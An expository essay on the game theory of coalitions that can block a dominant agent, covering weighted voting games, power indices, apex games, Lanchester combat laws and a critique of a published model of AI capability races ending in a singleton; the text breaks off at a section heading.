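# The smallest coalition that can block a single dominant agent

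## What it means to block a dominant agent

A blocking coalition is a group of agents whose refusal or resistance keeps another agent from getting its way. Such groups matter most when one agent, the dominant agent, is stronger than any other and is close to a threshold beyond which nobody could stop it. The dominant agent may be the largest party in a parliament, the strongest state on a continent or the company with the most capable AI system. The threshold may be a quota of votes, a military majority or a level of technology. The number of weaker agents needed to block the dominant agent depends a good deal on what blocking involves.

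Suppose one agent has power 10 and faces three others with powers 3, 4 and 5, and the side with more total power wins a fight. No single opponent can block the strong agent, and neither can any pair, since the strongest pair, 4 and 5, has a total of only 9. All three together have 12, which is enough. The smallest coalition that can block the strong agent therefore has three members.

### Winning, losing and blocking

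Game theorists study cases like this as simple games. *Simple Games* (Shapley, 1954), an early outline of the theory, defines them as games in which every coalition, meaning any set of players, either wins outright or can do nothing. *The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) adds the usual condition that a winning coalition still wins when more players join it. This is a drastic simplification, because a group that only delays the leader or makes its victory harder counts as losing. The model also treats everyone outside a coalition as opposed to it, so no one can be neutral.

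In a weighted game, each player has a weight that represents its votes, troops or other resources. A coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota, q. The standard notation is V(q; w₁, …, wₙ), and the fight above is V(12; 10, 5, 4, 3), because 12 is the smallest whole number above half the total weight of 22. The agent of power 10 wins with any one partner, and the other three win together. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 8* lists the same pattern of winning coalitions as an example, without weights.

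A player's weight can misrepresent its power. In V(5; 4, 3, 2) any two players win and nobody wins alone, so the game is the same as V(2; 1, 1, 1). The player with weight 4 has twice the resources of the weakest player but no more power. Some simple games can't be represented by weights. Valentiner and Volić give one with four players, in which players 1 and 2 win together, players 3 and 4 win together, and no other pair wins. If weights existed, each winning pair would have at least the quota q, so the four weights would add up to at least 2q. But 1 and 3 lose together, and so do 2 and 4, so the same four weights must add up to less than 2q, which is a contradiction. The procedure for amending Canada's constitution is a real example of a game without weights. This matters for blocking because allies' resources may be useful only in particular combinations (one has the ore and another the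 smelter), and then adding up their strength gives the wrong answer.

The literature has two definitions of "blocking", and they give different results when an agent of weight 10 faces agents of weights 3, 4 and 5. For Machover and Terrington (2014), in *Mathematical structures of simple voting games*, a coalition blocks if everyone outside it would lose even by acting together. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) uses the same definition. Airiau, like Valentiner and Volić, also requires that the blocking coalition itself be a losing one, able to stop others but unable to impose anything. On that narrower definition, V(12; 10, 5, 4, 3) has no blocking coalition, because one side wins however the four players split. The three weaker agents together therefore do not count as blocking the agent of weight 10, since they defeat it.

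Valentiner and Volić slip back to the broad sense when they discuss the "dual" of a game, in which a coalition wins exactly when the players outside it lose the original game. They identify the winning coalitions of the dual with the blocking coalitions of the original, which holds only if a blocking coalition may also be a winning one. The broad definition is better for the problem of a dominant agent, because a group that can beat the agent can also stop it.

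### Minimum and minimal

The same four agents now sit on a board that needs 18 of its 22 votes to act. The agent with 10 votes wants a decision that the others dislike. The agent with 5 votes can block it alone, since at most 17 votes remain if that agent refuses. The agents with 4 and 3 votes cannot block it individually, since 18 or 19 votes could remain, but they can block it together, since that leaves at most 15.

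The opponents therefore have two *minimal* blocking coalitions, the agent with 5 votes alone and the pair with 3 and 4 votes. A blocking coalition is minimal if it can no longer block once any one member leaves. Only the agent with 5 votes forms a *minimum* blocking coalition, which is one with the fewest members. The two terms are easy to confuse. The size of a minimum coalition is the smallest number of opponents that can block, while a list of the minimal coalitions gives every way to block without an unneeded member.

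A member is pivotal if the block would fail without it. Both members of the pair with 3 and 4 votes are pivotal. If all three opponents refuse, none of them is pivotal, because any one could change sides and the other two would still withhold enough votes. This makes the larger group safer against a single defection, but it also gives each member less reason to think its own effort matters.

A coalition can be small in a third sense, by having little total weight. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that people form coalitions they believe are just large enough to win, which he called the size principle. In a 100-seat parliament where five parties hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4 seats, any two of the three largest parties have a majority. If partners share power in proportion to their seats, the party with 26 gets about 39 percent of the power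 by joining the largest party and 51 percent by joining the party with 25. The party with 25 also gets a larger share by joining the party with 26 than by joining the largest. So the two govern together with 51 seats and exclude the largest party.

Riker derived the principle under the strict conditions that one side's gain is the other's loss, players can pay one another, and everyone is rational and perfectly informed. Blocking a would-be hegemon fits these conditions only loosely, because the members mainly gain safety, and an extra ally does not reduce the others' safety the way an extra governing party leaves fewer ministries for its partners. Eric Browne raised a more practical objection in 1971, that leaders who cannot rely on their own parties to vote together have a reason to recruit more support than they need.

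The size of a coalition also depends on who counts as one agent. Valentiner and Volić show how to combine players who always act in unison, such as a party's representatives who all vote the same way, into a single player. If the agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 merged permanently, they would become one agent of power 12, which could block the agent of power 10 alone, so the smallest blocking coalition would have one member. The coalition would still have three members, each with its own interests to satisfy, if they only pooled their resources and remained separate agents.

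### Denial, outweighing and outracing

People use "blocking" for at least three tasks, and a coalition that is big enough for one may be hopeless at another.

*Denial* means withholding something the leader needs, such as votes, supplies or access to territory. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can do this alone by vetoing a resolution. The number of agents who must refuse depends on how much the leader needs from them, and denial doesn't work if the leader needs nothing. In the running example, all three opponents must refuse if the quota is 12, any two are enough if it is 16, and any one is enough if it is 20. Members of the coalition don't have to fight or do anything else together beyond refusing.

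*Outweighing* an agent means being stronger than it in a fight. To outweigh an agent of power 10, the opponents must bring a combined power of more than 10 to the same battle, whatever any voting rule requires. This is often harder than denial. In V(3; 1, 1, 1, 1), for example, two players can stop the other two from acting but cannot act themselves. Denial and outweighing require the same coalition only when every possible split of the players has a winning side, as in the original case of 10 against 3, 4 and 5.

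*Outracing* means reaching the threshold before the leader does. Adding up members' capabilities is least reliable here, because their combined capability depends on how well their staff, machines and ideas work together. An agreement between three laboratories with capabilities of 3, 4 and 5 does not by itself create a laboratory with a capability of 12. If the coalition succeeds, it becomes a new agent past the threshold, and anyone outside it may be no safer than before.

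### Other meanings of "block" and "dominant"

The theory of the core, a part of cooperative game theory, deals with how a group divides its gains. In this theory, a coalition "blocks" an allocation if its members could do better on their own. Suppose three people divide a cake by majority vote. If someone proposes equal thirds, any two of them can block the proposal by taking half each. For every proposal, some pair can do better, so the core, the set of allocations that no coalition can block, is empty. Blocking in this sense means leaving for a better deal, so it bears on whether allies will stay together but has little to do with whether they are strong enough to stop someone else.

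"Dominant" also has a technical meaning. In *Coalition Formation in Simple Games with Dominant Players*, Peleg calls a player dominant if it holds a "strict majority" inside some winning coalition. Formally, if the coalition's other members could win with some set of outsiders, the player must be able to win with the same outsiders without them. There must also be at least one set of outsiders with which the player could win but the other members could not. In a weighted game where two coalitions with no shared members cannot both win, at most one player is dominant, and no other player has a greater weight.

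However, the strongest player is not always dominant. In Peleg's example V(4; 2, 1, 1, 1), the player with weight 2 has a veto, since the others together have only 3 of the 4 votes needed to win, but it is not dominant. The party with 40 seats in the parliament above is not dominant either. Each of the three big parties can replace any other in a majority, so 40 seats give a party no more power than 25. In the everyday sense, the dominant agent is just the strongest one, which includes leaders whose position is much weaker than it looks.

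Opponents seldom manage to form a majority coalition without a party that is dominant in the technical sense. Peleg examined data on nine European and Israeli democracies between 1917 and 1972 and found a dominant party in 81 of the 105 assemblies in which no party could govern alone. Of the majority coalitions that formed in assemblies with a dominant party, 83 included that party and 19 excluded it. Almost all the exclusions occurred where the dominant party stood at one end of the political spectrum, as the French Communists did in the late 1940s. These coalitions were formed to govern, so they are weak evidence about wars or technology races. But they do suggest that the other parties rarely unite against the leader just because they have the numbers, and that they also need to find it objectionable.

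### World domination as a threshold

The most extreme threshold is the one beyond which an agent controls the world. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order a "singleton" if it has a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent computer and a moral code that spreads to everyone because following it benefits them. An agent could create a singleton by using a decisive technological lead to stop others from catching up. Under this definition, a blocking coalition could itself become a singleton if it bound its members tightly and left no rival outside.

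A lead of that size is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use Bostrom's later definition of the term, advantages sufficient for complete world domination. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least equals the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.) They note in a footnote that if AI doesn't give the winner of the race such an advantage, the winner cannot dominate the other nations, at least if they act jointly. So an agent has a decisive strategic advantage if even a coalition of everyone else would fail to block it.

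That makes the threshold relative. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive against a rival one step behind. A leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. If so, rivals can block the leader by staying close behind it.

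Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a more demanding definition, under which the leader must get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could make this possible, partly because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. On that view, a rival whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack might be able to block the leader on its own. The threshold can also be economic. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when an early lead in AGI would become lasting economic dominance, and when it would shrink as rivals invest and imitate.

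### Strength, contribution and cohesion

Whatever the threshold, a block can fail in three ways. The group may lack the *strength* to deny, outweigh or outrace the leader. It may have enough strength but fail on *contribution*, because members would rather leave the effort to others. Or it may lack *cohesion*, so that members desert or attack one another before they stop the leader, or afterwards, when they no longer need each other. The agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 pass the test of strength, with a combined 12 against the leader's 10. Each of them is pivotal, so each has a good reason to contribute, but the leader can also break the block by winning over any one of them.

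## Counting the smallest coalition that is strong enough

Strength is the easiest of the three conditions to check. Anyone who knows the weights and the threshold needs only a few additions to find the smallest group that can stop the leader, though the sum is different for denial and for outweighing. The answer depends heavily on how the weaker agents compare with one another, so looking only at the leader and its closest rival can be badly misleading.

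### Denial

Suppose all the weights add up to W and the leader needs a total of q. In the worst case, everyone outside the blocking group joins the leader. If the group has weight B, the leader's side then has W − B, which falls short of q exactly when

B > W − q.

A group whose weight exceeds W − q blocks the leader whatever the bystanders do. Such a group exists only if the leader's weight is below q, because otherwise the other agents together hold at most W − q.

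Ranking the other agents from heaviest to lightest and adding their weights in that order until the total exceeds W − q gives the smallest group that can block. No smaller group can do it, because the k heaviest agents weigh at least as much as any other k, so if they fall short, every group of k does too. In the thesis *Algorithmic and complexity aspects of simple coalitional games*, the computer scientist Haris Aziz calls the size of the smallest blocking coalition the "width" of a game and computes it this way.

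Company votes are a good example because the law often sets a high quota. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a special resolution needs a majority of at least 75 percent, so blocking one takes more than 25 percent. Suppose six shareholders hold 60, 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 percent of the votes, and the largest wants to pass a special resolution. The holders of 12 and 9 percent have only 21 percent together, so no two of the other shareholders can block it. With the holder of 8 percent they have 29 percent, so three can.

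Some other trios can also block, such as the holders of 12, 9 and 5 percent. The holders of 12, 8 and 5 percent fail by the narrowest margin, because their combined 25 percent leaves the other side with exactly the 75 percent it needs. Without the holder of 12 percent, no trio can block, so the remaining four must all refuse.

The count of three assumes that every bystander sides with the leader, but the number needed to block depends on how the rules treat shareholders who don't vote. For a written resolution, the Act requires 75 percent of the total voting rights, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, and the largest shareholder must win over another 15 percent. In a poll at a meeting, only the votes cast count. If the holders of 8, 6 and 5 percent don't vote, the holders of 12 and 9 can block by themselves, because 60 is only 74 percent of the 81 votes cast. If the holder of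 9 doesn't vote either, the resolution passes easily.

Sometimes the leader has to pass several tests at once. Suppose the same shareholder also needs the consent of two of the company's three lenders. Blocking the shareholder vote takes three agents, but two lenders can stop the plan on their own. Aziz's thesis shows that the smallest coalition that can block a leader facing several weighted tests is easy to find, since one can count the fewest agents needed to block each test and take the lowest number. It also shows that finding the smallest coalition that can pass all the tests is NP-hard, even with two tests, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Blockers can concentrate on the test where the leader is weakest, an advantage that adding up everyone's overall "power" would hide.

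### Weight is not voting power

An agent's weight can misrepresent its power, so game theorists measure power separately. One common measure, the Banzhaf index, depends on the number of coalitions in which an agent makes the difference between winning and losing (Aziz and Paterson, 2008, *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*). In the company above, the largest shareholder makes the difference in 22 coalitions, and the others, from largest to smallest, do so in 8, 6, 4, 4 and 2. Dividing by the total of 46 gives the largest shareholder 48 percent of the power, although it has 60 percent of the votes. The shareholders with 8 and 6 percent of the votes have the same power, since either can replace the other in any blocking coalition.

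The gap between weight and power can be much wider. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives the example of two players with weights T − 1 and 1, where a proposal needs a total weight of T to pass. If T is 100, the larger player has 99 times the weight of the smaller one, but nothing passes unless both agree, so they have equal power.

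A leader can also have more power than its share of the votes. Suppose a leader has 100 votes, 99 other players have one vote each, and a coalition needs 100 votes to win. The leader has barely more than half the votes but all of the power. The Shapley–Shubik index measures an agent's power as the chance that it turns a losing group into a winning one when everyone joins in random order. Gafni and colleagues prove that, by this index, the combined power of players with more than one vote is never more than twice their combined share of the votes, so this example is close to that limit. The Banzhaf index has no such limit. Neither index can replace the count, because both average over all the coalitions that might form, while blocking takes just one that is big enough.

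### Essential inputs

A single agent can block the leader if it is the only other agent that can supply something the leader needs. Game theorists call such an agent a vetoer, meaning that all the others together could not win without it. In a weighted game, an agent is a vetoer if its weight is more than W − q, the total weight minus the quota, but the only supplier of an essential mineral or machine may have little weight by other measures.

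Having several ways to win doesn't help if they all require the same agent. Valentiner and Volić describe a four-player game in which player 2 can win either with player 1 or with players 3 and 4 together. Nobody can win without player 2, so player 2 can block both coalitions by refusing to join.

The smallest blocking coalition grows with the number of suppliers the leader can substitute for one another. If each of three suppliers could meet all of the leader's need, all three must refuse to supply it, and a fourth such supplier raises the number to four. A single supplier can therefore block the leader only while it has a monopoly, and the leader has good reason to end that monopoly by finding a new source or building its own.

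A vetoer also has a strong bargaining position. In the core, where no group can do better by leaving, vetoers get the whole gain, because a coalition can leave out any other agent and still win. According to results collected in Aziz's thesis, the nucleolus, a standard rule for dividing gains, gives the leader and its supplier half each if they are the only two agents the project can't do without. A lone blocker doesn't have to coordinate with anybody, but by blocking it may give up half of a very large gain.

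### Apex games

Apex games are at the other extreme. One major player, the apex player, can win with any one of the minor players, and the minor players can win without it only if they all unite. Montero (1999), in *Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel*, gives weights for the general case. With n players, the apex player has n − 2 votes, each of the n − 1 minor players has one, and a majority is n − 1. The total is 2n − 3, so blocking takes more than n − 2 votes, and the minor players can block the apex player only if they all refuse to join it. With five players the game is V(4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). Three minor players together have as many votes as the apex player, but they can't stop it if the fourth joins it.

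This makes blocking hard in apex games. Each minor player can either join the other minor players in an alliance that any one of them can break, or compete with them to become the apex player's partner. Montero models this choice as bargaining over a prize. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division of the prize among its members. If they all accept, the game ends. If anyone refuses, a new round begins. In the five-player game, the apex player can expect 3/7 of the prize and each minor player 1/7, in proportion to their votes.

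Montero's equations also give the chance that the minor players unite. If all five players are patient and equally likely to propose, the coalition of all four minor players forms one time in five. If a player's chance of proposing is proportional to its votes, that coalition forms three times in seven. The minor players unite more often when the leader makes more of the proposals because they then make fewer offers to the leader, which keeps its expected share the same. In both cases the leader usually finds a partner. However, the players in this model care only about their share of the prize. Minor players who feared what the leader would do after winning would have a stronger reason to stay together.

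### Outweighing

If bystanders stay neutral, we can find the smallest coalition that outweighs a leader by adding up its rivals' power, again from the strongest down, until the total is greater than the leader's. The coalition's size then depends on how quickly power falls from each agent to the next, and no longer on W or q.

Suppose the leader has power 1 and the others have 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first two rivals have a total of 5/6, which is less than 1, but the third brings the total to 13/12, so three rivals are enough.

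Now suppose each agent is half as strong as the one above it, so that the powers are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The strongest rival is as strong as before. But as rivals join the coalition, its total power goes from 1/2 to 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16, always short of the leader by the power of the last member to join. No finite number of rivals can outweigh the leader. One half is the largest ratio for which this is true. With a ratio of 51 percent, five rivals would be enough.

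A more general pattern is a power law, in which the agent ranked r has power r⁻ˢ. The larger the exponent s, the faster power falls with rank. The first example above has s = 1. However many rivals join, their total stays below

1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = ζ(s) − 1,

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The rivals can outweigh a leader of power 1 only if ζ(s) is greater than 2. The function falls as s rises, and Stephan (2005), in *Decimal expansion of the solution to zeta(x) = 2*, puts the point at which it equals 2 at about 1.7286. For any exponent from there upward, no number of rivals is enough.

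| Exponent s | Power of the strongest rival (leader = 1) | Rivals needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 1.7 | 0.31 | 106 |
| 1.73 or more | 0.30 or less | no number is enough |

The lower rows show that the strongest rival's power is a poor guide to how many rivals are needed to outweigh the leader. Between s = 1.5 and s = 1.7, that power drops only from 0.35 to 0.31, but the number of rivals needed rises from 10 to 106. In a world of 100 agents, no coalition could outweigh the leader at s = 1.7. A coalition of a hundred members is also hardly realistic, so in practice the chance of outweighing the leader disappears somewhat before the mathematical limit.

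All these numbers depend on bystanders staying out of the fight. If a fifth agent with power 1/5 joins the leader in the earlier example with powers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the leader's side has 1.2 against the three rivals' 1.08, so the rivals need the fifth agent on their side to win. If every bystander sides with the leader, the coalition needs more than half of all power, the same threshold as for denial under simple majority rule. The numbers also depend on power staying fixed, although a leader's capabilities may grow while its rivals are still organizing.

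### Fighting together or one at a time

Three rivals that are strong enough together may be far too weak if they arrive separately. The best-known model of this comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked on it during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. A red force of R units fights a green force of G units. Each red unit destroys r enemy units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g, so

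dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, it stays positive, so green can't win. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call the result the square law.

Suppose a leader has 10 units, its rivals have 4 each, and all units are equally effective. Three rivals fighting together have 12 units and a strength of 12² = 144, which beats the leader's 10² = 100. Two together have only 8² = 64 and lose, so the smallest winning coalition has three members. If the rivals instead attack one at a time, each of the first six reduces the leader's strength by only 4² = 16 before being destroyed. That leaves the leader with a strength of 4, or two units, and the seventh rival defeats it.

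In general, rivals of size p who attack together can beat a leader of size L if there are more than L/p of them. If they attack one by one, there must be more than (L/p)² of them. Here L/p is 2.5, and its square is 6.25. The stronger the leader is compared with each rival, the more the rivals lose by failing to coordinate. If the leader were ten times as large as each rival, it would take 11 rivals to beat it together, but 101 to beat it one by one.

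In this model, doubling the leader's numbers adds more strength than doubling its units' effectiveness. If its units became twice as effective, its strength would be 200, and four rivals together could still beat it. If it had twice as many units, its strength would be 400, and beating it would take six rivals. MacKay warns against counting each tank as, say, 30 soldiers, adding the result to the number of troops and then applying the square law. This common mistake squares the effectiveness of the weapons as well as the number of units. A coalition's strength is its total number of units squared, multiplied by their *average* effectiveness.

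The square law describes only some kinds of fighting. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies it to direct fire, where each side can aim at the other's units, and assumes that neither side gets reinforcements. In ancient hand-to-hand combat and indirect fire, such as shelling an area, strength is proportional to numbers. Under this linear law, the leader with 10 units loses four in each battle and loses to the third rival, so it makes no difference whether the rivals attack together or one at a time.

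The square law also has an exception that favors a technologically superior leader. A few very effective units facing a crowd of weaker ones never run out of targets, while most of the crowd can't engage them. MacKay shows that the small force can then win at least the early stages of a battle it would clearly lose under the square law, although it may still lose in the end.

Real battles don't settle which law is right. According to MacKay, the fit to well-documented battles such as Kursk is not very good, and the best-fitting exponent varies enormously between battles. He expects this, because data are hard to collect amid the constant slaughter the model describes, and battles with good data tend to be strings of small engagements. Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of only about 0.7. Taken literally, this would mean that two rivals could beat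 the leader by attacking separately but not by attacking together. That more likely reflects the limits of the data than a real advantage to attacking separately. A joint attack takes three rivals whatever the exponent, because the outcome depends only on whether their combined strength of 12 exceeds the leader's 10. The number needed for separate attacks is a guess, anywhere from two to seven.

### The cheapest coalition

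The smallest coalition is the best one to organize if every member takes the same effort to recruit. Usually some take more, because they trade with the leader or are its neighbors. The problem is then to find the members who take the least total effort to recruit and whose combined weight is greater than W − q. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing which items to pack when each has its own weight and value.

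Suppose the company's 12 percent shareholder is also a supplier that would lose a big contract with the largest shareholder, so its cooperation costs 20. The holders of 9 and 8 percent cost 4 each, and those of 6 and 5 percent cost 3 each. Every blocking trio includes the supplier, and the cheapest costs 27. The other four shareholders can block without it at a cost of 14. The cheapest coalition has one more member than the smallest but costs about half as much.

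Even among coalitions of the same size, adding the largest shareholders first can cost more than necessary. If each shareholder's price equals its percentage of the votes, the trio of 12, 9 and 8 costs 29, while 12, 9 and 5 costs only 26. The cheapest coalition is then the one whose weight is as little above the bar as possible. Aziz's thesis, which treats the costs as bribes, proves that finding it is NP-hard, although the problem is easy if everyone has the same price. The cheapest coalition may also be one of the most fragile, because a coalition that only just passes the bar fails if any member leaves.

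The computational difficulty matters less than it sounds for coalitions of states or large companies. Five potential members can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form about a million, which a computer can check almost instantly. Fifty can form more than a quadrillion, but standard methods are still fast if the weights are modest whole numbers, such as percentages. Finding out the true costs is much harder, since each potential member can ask for more by exaggerating its own.

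## Stopping an agent that grows faster as it gets stronger

The calculations so far hold everyone's power fixed. That is reasonable for a shareholder vote, but not for a race between agents that grow faster as they get stronger. A company with better AI can attract more investment and use the AI in its own research, so its lead may grow while its rivals negotiate. The size of a blocking coalition then depends on how fast its members grow as well as how strong they are when they join.

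Nathan Langley modeled such a race in a May 2026 paper, *The Singleton Attractor*. Langley had posted an earlier version online, *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, under the name ninjahawk, and it makes stronger claims than the paper. The model is simple enough to check by hand, and two of its results about coalitions rest on incompatible assumptions.

### The growth equation

Each agent has a capability, S, which is a single number. It grows at the rate

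dS/dt = S^(1−β) × the agent's share of resources.

The exponent β measures how strongly returns diminish. If β is positive, an agent with constant resources grows by a smaller percentage as it gets stronger. If β is zero, the percentage stays the same, so growth is exponential. If β is negative, the percentage rises as the agent gets stronger, and its capability S reaches infinity in a finite time. With β at −0.3, an agent with capability 3 and all the resources would reach infinite capability in about 2.4 units of time.

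Langley makes β positive for weak agents and negative for agents above a threshold, T. The idea is that a sufficiently capable agent can improve itself faster than further improvements get harder to find. A coalition therefore has to stop the agent from crossing T, or cross it first.

Resources also depend on capability. An agent with capability S gets a share equal to S^α divided by the sum of S^α over all agents. An agent with twice another's capability therefore gets twice the resources if α is 1 and four times the resources if α is 2.

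Under the two rules together, an agent below the threshold grows in proportion to S^(1+α−β). A stronger agent always gains more than a weaker one, so no agent overtakes the leader. When α is greater than β, the leader also grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio between its strength and the others' increases. In ninjahawk's simulations with ten agents, the initial leader won all 200 trials.

Most of the leader's advantage comes from crossing the threshold at which β changes. In one comparison, two agents started from the same positions with and without that change. After 6.8 units of time, the leader was 1.55 times as capable as its rival if β stayed constant, and about 19 million times as capable if the leader had crossed the threshold. Random shocks to growth sometimes changed which agent won. With the largest shocks, the initial leader won only 47 percent of the time, but one of the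 two agents still became dominant in every trial.

### Eight members fail and two succeed

In both of Langley's coalition results, the leader starts with capability 1.1 and each rival with 1.0. The threshold is 3, and β is 0.5 below it.

In Theorem 6.1, the members pool their claim on resources, divide what they get and grow separately. Eight members fail to stop the leader when α is 1. Their combined capability is 8 against the leader's 1.1, so together they receive 88 percent of the resources. But each member gets only 11 percent while the leader gets 12 percent, so the leader reaches the threshold before any of them.

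Under Theorem 6.2, however, just two members are enough to stop the same leader, provided that α is at least about 0.64. At α = 1, a coalition of two therefore succeeds while a coalition of eight fails, even though the agents are the same.

This happens because the members grow differently in the two theorems. In Theorem 6.2, the pair's combined capability grows as if it belonged to one agent, and a single agent with capability 2 grows much faster than two agents with capability 1 each that share the same resources. But Langley still requires each member to reach the threshold separately, so the combined capability has to grow from 2 to 6 while the leader grows from 1.1 to 3.

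That combines parts of two different assumptions. If the two members are one agent, that agent has to reach 3, not 6, and it starts ahead of the leader. If they are two agents, they can't grow as fast as one agent twice the size of each. The figure of 0.64 follows from the mixed assumptions, but it doesn't describe either kind of coalition.

Theorem 6.1 is consistent, but the eight-member case does not support the post's conclusion that "Coalition pooling is self-defeating". At α = 1, pooling has no effect. Eight separate agents with capability 1 would each get 1/9.1 of the resources, or 11 percent, which is what each gets in the coalition. The leader wins because it started ahead and pooling did not change that.

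The effect of pooling depends heavily on α. At α = 2, pooling cuts the leader's share from 13 percent to 2 percent and raises each member's from 10.9 percent to 12.3 percent. At α = 0.5, it raises the leader's share from 12 percent to 27 percent and lowers each member's from 11 percent to 9 percent. Members would do better to claim their resources separately in this case, because resources rise less than proportionally with capability, and one bloc of capability 8 has a weaker claim than eight agents of capability 1 have together.

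### How many members it takes

The results below for the coalition's size are new calculations from Langley's equations and don't appear in the paper. They assume throughout that β is constant up to the threshold, and they count a coalition as successful if it, or one of its members, reaches the threshold before the leader.

**Full merger.** N agents with capability c become one agent with capability Nc. The merged agent follows the same growth law as the leader, so whichever of them starts ahead gets to the threshold first. If the leader starts at x₀, the merger wins when

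Nc > x₀.

This is the rule for outweighing from the previous section, and it does not depend on α or β. Against a leader of capability 1.1, two agents of capability 1 are enough, as are three of capability 0.5.

**Equal division.** The members claim resources as a bloc, share them equally and grow separately. If each of the N members has capability y, the bloc's capability is Ny and its claim is (Ny)^α. Each member gets one Nth of that, or N^(α−1) × y^α. For any given total of claims, a member therefore grows N^(α−1) times as fast as a lone agent of the same capability.

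To win, this boost must make up for the members' later start. Write γ for α − β. An agent that grows in proportion to S^(1+γ) needs time in proportion to s^(−γ) − T^(−γ) to get from s to T, as long as γ is positive. The total of all claims slows the leader and the members equally, so it cancels out. The members' handicap is the ratio of the two times,

K = (c^(−γ) − T^(−γ)) / (x₀^(−γ) − T^(−γ)),

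and they win if N^(α−1) is greater than K. If the members start behind the leader, K is greater than 1. No number of them can then win unless α is greater than 1, and if it is, they need

N > K^(1/(α−1)).

With α = 2 and members of capability 1, K is about 1.2, so two members are enough. With members of capability 0.5, K is 3.9 and the coalition needs four. If α is 1.25 instead, K for these weaker members is only about 2.5, but N must exceed K⁴, which is 40.6, so the coalition needs 41 members.

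Two members of capability 1 win under equal division only if α is above about 1.18, a much stricter condition than Langley's 0.64.

The members can also stay separate and give all the coalition's resources to one member, the champion. The others stop growing, but their capability still counts toward the coalition's claim. The coalition fails if the leader grows from x₀ to T before the champion grows from c to T. This arrangement has no equally simple formula, but the two times are easy to compute.

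The table gives the smallest winning coalition for members of capability 0.5, with the leader at 1.1, the threshold at 3 and β at 0.5.

| α | Full merger | One champion | Equal division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | no number is enough |
| 1.1 | 3 | 4 | about 4,900 |
| 1.25 | 3 | 4 | 41 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The same agents can need three partners or several thousand to stop the dominant agent, depending on how they divide their resources. Until the members have agreed on a division, their number, or even their combined capabilities, is of little use in predicting the outcome of this kind of race. Equal division is by far the worst choice for winning, although it seems the natural arrangement among partners who distrust each other.

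The size of the required coalition also depends heavily on α, which is hard to observe. For AI companies, α would describe how money, chips and staff follow capability. An equally dividing coalition gains anything only if a company that is twice as capable attracts more than twice the resources. That seems possible, since investors like to back the likely winner. But a rough estimate of α wouldn't be much use, because the required coalition grows more than a hundredfold when α falls from 1.25 to 1.1.

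Backing a champion works nearly as well as a merger in most rows, and no one has to dissolve a company or a state. But the other members have to stop growing and trust the champion with everything. They would stop one dominant agent by creating another, and would depend on promises the champion made when it was weak.

### A member takes the leader's place

A coalition stopped the outside leader in 56 of the settings Langley simulated. In all 56, a member of the coalition became the new singleton.

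Most of this result follows from the model's equations rather than from how alliances behave. Capability never falls in the model, and all the resources always go to someone, so some agent must eventually reach the threshold whatever the agents do. A coalition can't keep everyone below it, because an agent stops growing only when it has no resources. The coalition can stop the leader only by reaching the threshold first, so the model can't represent a coalition whose members agree that nobody should cross.

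Which member wins, and how soon it pulls ahead, depends on how the members divide resources. Members who start equal and divide everything equally stay equal. Small differences between them shrink in percentage terms while β is positive, but grow above the threshold.

Suppose two members cross at capabilities 3.03 and 3.00, and β is then −0.3. If they compete for resources with α = 1, the first is ten times as capable as the second by the time it reaches about 820. If they keep dividing their resources equally, the first is still less than twice as capable as the second after growing a millionfold to around 3 million, and it becomes ten times as capable only at about 780 million.

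A member does pull away in both cases, because the equation has no upper limit. But any physical limit on capability below the hundreds of millions would leave the equal partners fairly close together. So the result that one member always takes over is much less secure for a coalition that keeps its agreement to share than for one whose members go back to competing. (Whether real members would keep such an agreement after winning is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

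The simulations are also weak evidence that members will stay loyal before the threshold. ninjahawk let the members of an eight-agent coalition leave whenever that would increase their resources, and none did. According to the post, leaving would have reduced their share. But if α was 1 in that test, as the shares of 88, 12 and 11 percent imply, a member who left would have kept the 11 percent it had, so members had no incentive either way.

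A further test ran 50 trials each with no cooperation, cooperation that members could abandon, and perfect cooperation against whichever agent was in the lead. One agent came to dominate in every trial, and the average time until it had a tenfold lead was 10.09 in all three cases. The post concludes that cooperation changes which agent wins without delaying the result. A simpler explanation for averages that match to two decimal places is that pooling had little or no effect on how fast any agent grew. That would be expected at α = 1, but it is hard to reconcile with the post's remark that perfect cooperation did hold back the first leader.

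### Waiting makes the coalition larger

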